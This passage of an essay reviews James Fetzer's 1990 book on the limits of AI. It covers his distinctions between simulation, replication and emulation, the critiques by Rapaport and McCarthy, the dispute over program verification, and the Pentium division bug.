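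The book's last chapter, *Minds, Bodies, and Machines* (1990), discusses the laws of human beings and the laws of digital machines separately. This makes sense on a dispositional theory, because a law describes what a thing would do under given conditions, and two systems that behave alike today may still differ in what they would do tomorrow. The chapter opens with a defence of logic as a way to represent knowledge. Fetzer defines logical form broadly enough to include any formal property that bears on what signs mean and how their users treat them. He therefore accepts formal descriptions of habits but objects to treating the form as the whole of the mind.

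### Simulation, replication and emulation

Fetzer's three grades of likeness help explain why he does not consider matching behaviour enough. Simulation requires only the same outputs for the same inputs, replication requires similar processes as well, and emulation also requires the same kind of material. Computer scientists often use "emulation" to mean one machine reproducing the workings of another, regardless of material.

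Suppose two programs find the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, the largest whole number that divides both exactly. One uses Euclid's method, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder:

- 48 = 2 × 18 + 12
- 18 = 1 × 12 + 6
- 12 = 2 × 6 + 0

The last remainder above zero, 6, is the answer. The other program lists the divisors of 48 (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 48) and of 18 (1, 2, 3, 6, 9 and 18), then picks the largest number on both lists, which is also 6. The programs will also agree on every other pair of positive whole numbers, so each simulates the other. Neither replicates the other, because one works with remainders and the other compares lists. A person who uses Euclid's method on paper replicates the first program, at least roughly, but does not emulate it.

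The word "roughly" is vague. Rapaport asks how many processes have to be similar, and how similar, before one system replicates another. An older version of Euclid's method repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Starting with 48 and 18, it produces 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6. Whether this is the same process as repeated division depends on how finely we describe it. The same uncertainty arises when we compare a brain with a machine, because nobody has yet agreed on the right level of description.

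### What performance can show

A third way to find the answer is to look it up in a table, without calculating. A table covering every pair of numbers from 1 to 100 has 10,000 entries, and a machine that used it would match both programs within that range. Fetzer argues in his 2011 paper that the Turing test fails because it cannot distinguish a system that uses a mind from a mindless look-up table with the same outputs, and he takes Searle's Chinese Room to have established this. On this view, no level of performance proves that a system has a mind, because performance concerns only simulation, while having a mind depends on the process that produces the outputs.

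Performance still counts as evidence. A table for every pair of numbers up to a million would need a trillion entries, and a table of replies to every possible conversation could not fit in any real machine. When a system deals well with questions that nobody prepared it for, we can conclude that it is doing something more economical than looking up answers, but not that it is doing what people do. We can't conclude that from another person's performance alone either, but we also know that the other person has a similar brain, body and upbringing.

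Developers train language models on text that people wrote, so we should expect the models' answers to resemble human answers whether or not the underlying processes are alike. On Fetzer's view, a high score on a law exam shows that a model can answer law questions, which may be all its users need to know. Someone who wants to know whether it has a mind would do better to examine its internal workings, as the Anthropic researchers did when they altered a model's representation of Texas. By the same reasoning, a low score or a strange mistake does not prove that a system has no mind.

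By 2011 Fetzer had come to doubt that machines could even simulate particular people. He argued that a person's behaviour has so many causes, and each person's history is so distinctive, that a machine could not reliably match what that person would do outside scripted situations. He had once thought the key point was that digital machines lack minds, but he now held that a system with a mind would face the same obstacles. His argument is therefore about how hard people are to predict, and it gives no special reason to think that machines lack minds.

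### Dreams and algorithms

Between 1994 and 2001 Fetzer added what he called the "dynamic difference" between computers and minds. The version in the foreword to his 2001 collection runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs govern computers, and programs are causal models of algorithms.
2. An algorithm is a procedure that reaches a definite solution to a problem in a finite number of steps.
3. Most human thinking, including dreams, daydreams and ordinary thought, is not a procedure of this kind.
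4. Therefore, programs do not govern most human thinking, and minds are not computers.

The third premise is easy to believe. The smell of rain may remind someone of a school trip, then of an old friend, then of an unpaid bill. She is not solving a problem, and no particular thought counts as the answer. Fetzer also pointed out that dreams have no definite beginning or end. He counted perception as another exception, because it is fallible.

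Rapaport thinks the definition of an algorithm is too narrow for this purpose because it excludes some ordinary computing. An airline's booking system is meant to run until someone turns it off, and a chess program often makes a move that is good enough but not the best. If we drop the requirements that a procedure finish and always be right, much of the contrast with human thought disappears.

He also repeats his distinction between what is computable and what a system actually computes. In his 1998 reply to Fetzer, he notes that we can compute the motions of the planets from Kepler's laws, but arguably the planets do not compute anything. Human thought might likewise be computable without being computation, even if a computer could think by running algorithms.

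Rapaport's most direct reply is that a process can result from an algorithm without being one. A computer can drive a pen across paper and draw a continuous line, although the line is not a string of digits. Similarly, a program might produce a train of associations by letting activity spread from one item in a network to its neighbours. Dreams may be the mind's interpretation of random activity in the sleeping brain, and if a program can do the interpreting when we are awake, it might do it for dreams too. Rapaport admits that nobody knows what dreams are, so he offers this only as a possibility. That is enough to block Fetzer's argument, because Fetzer has to show that no algorithm could have such results. But the pen produces an actual line, and Fetzer could still ask whether the program would produce an actual dream or only a description of one.

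### Emotion and personal history

In work from 2008 and 2010, Fetzer added an "affective difference", which is that emotions, attitudes and personal histories influence how people move from one thought to the next but do not influence algorithms. The argument draws on his account of what a word means to a particular person, which includes the things of that kind the person has come across and the attitudes and emotions that resulted. "Dog" therefore means something different to a child bitten by a dog than to a child who grew up with a friendly one.

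Rapaport answers with a program that he and Karen Ehrlich developed. It works out the meaning of an unfamiliar word from the surrounding text and the reader's prior beliefs, which can include personal attitudes and experiences. With different prior beliefs, it may arrive at a different meaning for the same word in the same passage. He also cites several computational theories of emotion, the earliest of which Herbert Simon published in 1967.

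Rapaport is clearly right about history. Fetzer's premise is true of an algorithm as a set of written instructions, which stay the same whoever uses them, but it is false of a machine that follows those instructions and stores the results, because what the machine does next depends on what has happened to it. Emotion is less straightforward. A program can have a variable called "fear" that makes it avoid dogs, and this may reproduce the influence of fear on thought, but Rapaport's examples do not show whether anything in the machine is afraid.

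### When a simulation is the real thing

Rapaport agrees that a simulation is often not the thing it simulates. A simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, except perhaps people inside the simulation. But he thinks informational processes are different. A program that simulates adding 2 and 3 gets 5, and it has added them. A digital copy of a picture is a picture, and a program that simulates the analysis of a sentence has analysed it. On this view, if thinking is an informational process, a good enough simulation of it is also thinking.

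The examples are persuasive, but the argument depends mostly on the "if". On Fetzer's dispositional theory, understanding "wet" includes being able to feel the difference between wet and dry and to act on it. A simulation inside a computer with no sensors would have only part of that understanding. A robot that could find actual wet socks would have more, and Rapaport's reply is much stronger for such a robot.

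Fetzer (1997), in *Thinking and computing*, had already gone further than this reply allows for, arguing that computers cannot even compute without human users, because a user has to interpret what they do as solving a problem. Setzer takes a similar view of addition, holding that a computer combines numerals and the outcome coincides with the sum. This would deprive Rapaport of his best examples, but it is also a problem for Fetzer's dynamic argument. If computers are algorithmic only under a human interpretation, then being governed by algorithms does not distinguish the machines themselves from minds.

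## Expert systems, program verification and the verdict of reviewers

The middle chapters of Fetzer's book are more about how far people can rely on machines than about whether machines have minds. Chapters 4 and 5 deal with knowledge. Throughout his work on computers, Fetzer draws an important distinction between what we can know for certain, because it follows from definitions and rules, and what we know about physical things from experience, which could turn out to be wrong. We can work out that 3 × 4 is 12, but we expect a particular calculator to display 12 only because calculators like it have worked before.

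### Choosing the expert

In the sixth chapter, *Expert Systems*, Fetzer (1990) calls the expert system perhaps the most important conception AI researchers had yet devised. He defines a domain as a class of problems that need solutions, and an expert as someone prepared to solve them. An expert system is a program that can pass on an expert's solutions to people who face problems in that domain. Its attraction is that it makes one specialist's limited knowledge available in almost unlimited supply.

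This definition does not require the expert's solutions to be right. A doctor and a faith healer may both be prepared to treat a fever, and a program could contain the advice of either. Fetzer regards choosing the right expert as the central problem for such systems. The choice is hard because the people who most need the system usually know too little about the domain to judge whose advice it should contain.

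McCarthy replied in his review of the book that experts mostly agree with one another. He thought the real limit of expert systems was that they were collections of rules of thumb. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) had already described them as "brittle", meaning hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind, because they lacked the common sense that almost everyone has. His examples included MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of diarrhoea first.

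McCarthy's example is hard for Fetzer to answer, because a different expert would not have helped. Any competent doctor knows that cholera patients need fluids, and the program failed because nobody had thought to write that down. Fetzer's problem is more serious in fields where competent people disagree, such as the treatment of chronic back pain.

### What a proof about a program can prove

The eighth chapter of Fetzer (1990), *Program Verification*, follows a chapter on ways of storing knowledge in a machine. It begins with a remark by the AI researcher Drew McDermott about R1, an expert system that configured VAX-11 computers. "Finished programs, by definition, have no bugs," McDermott wrote, whereas finished experts are dead. He worried that some of R1's supporters thought of it as a program rather than an expert, and so did not realise it would always make mistakes.

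Testing can rarely show that a program has no bugs, because there are usually too many possible inputs to try. Program verification is the attempt to prove it instead. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do, and then proves that the program meets it for every permitted input.

Euclid's method of repeated division is a simple case. For 48 and 18, the first step divides 48 by 18 and keeps 18 and the remainder, 12. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides 12, because 12 = 48 − 2 × 18, and for the same reason any number that divides both 18 and 12 also divides 48. The step therefore leaves the common divisors unchanged, and so does every later step. The remainders get smaller each time and cannot go below zero, so the procedure always reaches an answer. The same reasoning works for every pair of positive whole numbers.

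This proves something about a method, but not that a particular laptop will display 6 when someone runs the method on it. In *Program verification* (1988), published in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, Fetzer argued that the idea of verification depends on an ambiguity between the two. He held that we can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which are causal models of those structures. He concluded that a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

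The argument concerns what we can know about a machine and does not depend on Fetzer's theory of signs, so someone who thinks that computers have minds could accept it.

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had attacked program verification on other grounds in 1979. The logician Jon Barwise describes both disputes in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). DeMillo and his co-authors held that mathematicians come to trust a proof because others read it and look for errors, and that hardly anyone wants to read long, boring proofs about programs. Fetzer thought they had confused proofs with the sketches of proofs that journals print. His own objection applies even to a flawless proof that everyone has checked.

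Three verification researchers, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, reduced his argument to roughly these steps:

1. Program verification aims to guarantee, by mathematics, how a program will perform.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which machines cannot execute, but not for programs, which they can.
3. People who keep trying to give guarantees that nobody can have will gain little and may lose a lot.

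Fetzer called their summary reasonable, as long as the first step described what advocates of verification believed.

### Whether anyone had promised certainty

Ten researchers attacked that first step in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the magazine (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of setting up a "straw man" and of citing almost none of the literature on verification, in which many authors had carefully described the limits of proof. They also said he was wrong to deny that people can verify programs in assembly language, which is close to a machine's own instructions. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the editors for publishing it.

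Fetzer called his ten critics "The Gang of Ten" and compared them to religious zealots. He conceded that his sentence about assembly language might be literally false, but said he had been thinking of systems such as cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight. He suggested that the ten might like to go along on one and verify the new programs as they appeared. The editor-in-chief, Peter Denning, replied that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision. Rapaport's reading list *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012) includes fourteen letters that the magazine printed about the article in 1989.

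Fetzer's main evidence for the first step was the work of Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification. In 1969 Hoare wrote that we can in principle discover from a program's text all the consequences of running it in any given environment "by means of purely deductive reasoning". This is close to the view Fetzer attacked. But Hoare also wrote that proofs of a program, its compiler (the program that translates it into machine instructions) and the hardware would allow predictions with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". In 1986 he described computers as mathematical machines and programs as mathematical expressions, but added that "all the actual evidence is against" these principles. The mathematician Richard Dudley complained in a letter to Barwise that both Barwise and Fetzer had left out that qualification.

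The dispute continued on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. In *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position*, Fetzer (1990) wrote that he had attacked Hoare's position, not the verification community, and that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Charlie Martin, who had been a student intern at a verification company, replied that Fetzer's point was as widely known as the fact that ice melts. He quoted a 1985 paper by Donald Good, one of the ten signatories. Good listed several reasons why a proved program might still go wrong, including faulty hardware, and wrote that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes".

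The first step therefore describes the field in 1988 poorly and is only partly fair to Hoare. But John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the magazine invited to put the dispute in perspective, thought that verification researchers had oversold their work.

### Models and machines

Barwise answers the second step by arguing that verifiers prove theorems about a mathematical model of a computer, and that these theorems apply to the actual computer to the extent that the model fits it. He agrees with Fetzer that we usually cannot prove that a model fits, but points out that this is true of all applied mathematics. Dudley gives the example of a satellite, whose orbit we can predict very accurately without claiming to prove where it will be.

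Fetzer distinguishes "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from "relative" verification, which applies to physical systems but is not conclusive. He and Barwise disagree about how much the difference matters. Bevier and his colleagues think it hardly matters, because a physical logic gate behaves so much like the logical function it implements. Barwise also thinks that our models of computers are better than most, since we built the machines and understand them fairly well.

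*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a system safety mailing list, offers a much shorter refutation of the claim that verifying a running program is impossible. If the specification is a logical truth, it holds whatever happens, so we can prove in one step that any program meets it, including one running on a physical machine. This does refute the claim, but a computer that catches fire meets the same specification, so the proof guarantees nothing that a user would want.

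McCarthy (1989) gives a more useful reply in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*. He imagines a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification relates the program's outputs to its inputs, for example by requiring it to clear an aircraft to land only after receiving a signal that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Another specification requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots and the absence of aircraft that are not using the system. McCarthy compares the two specifications to ordering someone to do something and getting them to do it.

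Barwise thinks the second kind of specification causes more trouble in practice. He writes that many so-called bugs are situations the program's designers failed to anticipate, rather than errors in the program. In 1960, for example, an American early-warning system mistook radar echoes from the rising moon for a missile attack. Proving that its software met its specification would not have prevented this mistake if the specification didn't account for the moon.

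### The Pentium division error

In 1994, four years after Fetzer's book came out, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. When dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, an affected chip gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The processor calculated each answer one digit at a time, using a built-in table to choose the digits. Five entries in the table contained 0 instead of 2. Intel set aside $475 million, mainly to replace the chips.

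The chips worked as designed, but the design contained an error, so every chip with that design gave the same wrong answers. A proof can catch such an error because a table of digits is as abstract as Euclid's method. A verifier has to show that whichever entry the processor uses, the amount left to divide stays small enough for the later digits to make up the difference, and this proof fails with the five wrong entries. Chip makers invested much more in this kind of work after 1994, and researchers working with Intel's competitor AMD produced a computer-checked proof of the division procedure in AMD's K5 processor.

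A physical fault can make even a correctly designed chip give a wrong answer. If a stray particle changes a 1 to a 0 during a division, for example, that one division comes out wrong. No proof about the design can rule this out, so engineers test chips, add circuits that detect errors and measure how often failures happen.

The Pentium case gives Fetzer some support. Before the discovery, someone could have proved a program correct by assuming that the processor divided correctly. The reasoning would have been valid, but one premise was false, as Nicely found by running the machine. McCarthy had included this danger, that the manual may describe the machine incorrectly, in his 1989 list of things that can go wrong with a verified program. But the case also counts against Fetzer's third step, because more verification would have caught the error before Intel sold the chips.

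By then Fetzer had weakened the third step. He told the ten letter-writers that verification had some use, but that people should not pursue it in the false belief that it could guarantee a program's performance. McCarthy and Barwise did not hold that belief, but both thought verification made programs more reliable. After Fetzer's concession, most of the remaining disagreement was about emphasis.

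The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounted the dispute in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), his history of computer proof. Reviewers and readers of that history still disagree about Fetzer. Clayton (2002) wrote in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* that to a working programmer Fetzer's critique "smacks of philosophers dancing on pinheads", while the 1979 attack still rang true. The historian Edgar Daylight thinks that computer scientists ridiculed Fetzer for making a sound distinction, and that MacKenzie's book should be mandatory reading for them. Daylight later added that Fetzer's criticism fits Hoare better than Edsger Dijkstra, the other pioneer he cited. In a 1993 debate, Dijkstra said that "no wise mathematician makes claims to infallibility".

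### Verification in 2026

*The Proof of Correctness Wars*, a later column in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that working programmers kept ignoring formal proof long after the insults had stopped. A large part of the reason was the effort that proofs required. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about twenty person-years.

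AI is reducing that cost. AI systems can now write formal proofs as well as programs, and by late 2026 computer checkers had passed AI-written proofs that settled long-standing problems in mathematics. A checker tests each step against the rules of logic, so nobody has to read the proof line by line or trust the AI system that wrote it. This largely answers the 1979 objection that nobody would read proofs about programs. It is also close to what verification researchers had wanted. McCarthy wrote that they had always expected the proofs to be too long and dull to check by hand.

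Fetzer's second step still holds despite all this. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and an AI-written proof would need the same assumption. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change data in some memory chips without writing to it, by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of memory cells. A proof that assumes memory keeps what a program stores there is still valid, but it does not apply to a machine with such a chip. Proof checkers also run on physical computers, so a computer might have malfunctioned when its checker accepted a proof. That is very unlikely, especially if several checkers on different machines agree, but we know this from experience with computers.

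AI-written proofs also don't ensure that the specification is right. An AI system may prove exactly what someone specified when that person should have specified something else. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in deciding what to prove.

### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers mostly agree that Fetzer's book is demanding. According to the ACM's notice, *Book review*, the argument is straightforward, but the book is not accessible to beginners and the text seems at times "deliberately abstract". Jan Woleński, reviewing it in the logic journal *Studia Logica* in 1992, described it as a general survey of AI and its foundational problems, with discussions ranging from very elementary to quite advanced.

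Edmund Chattoe of the University of Sussex was more enthusiastic. In lines that Fetzer's publisher chose to advertise the book, he called the arguments "careful and rigorous" and praised its "top class summary of the problems of Knowledge Representation". Publishers choose favourable lines, so these may omit any reservations he had, but even here he described the book as "high level". He praised it mainly as a survey and work of reference, and a reader could agree with him without accepting that digital machines lack minds.

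McCarthy's review was the most hostile. Besides his objections about signs and experts, he complained that Fetzer ignored logic-based AI, which McCarthy had pioneered. In this approach, programmers write knowledge as sentences of formal logic, and the machine draws conclusions from them. The omission is serious in a book about the scope and limits of AI. Fetzer does defend logic as a way to represent knowledge, but he doesn't assess what researchers had done with it.

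McCarthy also thought Fetzer was asking the wrong question. McCarthy had spent decades on how to give machines common-sense knowledge they could reason with, and for that work it hardly matters whether the result counts as a mind. But the question is very important to someone who wants to know what thinking is, which Newell and Simon's hypothesis was partly meant to explain.

PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, shows 152 citations for the book, compared with 282 for Newell and Simon's lecture and 133 for Fetzer's 1991 textbook *Philosophy and Cognitive Science*. Writers on signs and machine minds, such as Konderak, use its definition of a semiotic system. The book seems to have mattered less in the debate about verification, where people usually cite Fetzer's 1988 article, which he reprinted in *Computers and Cognition*. Rapaport's reading list on verification includes that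 article and several of Fetzer's later papers, but not the 1990 book.
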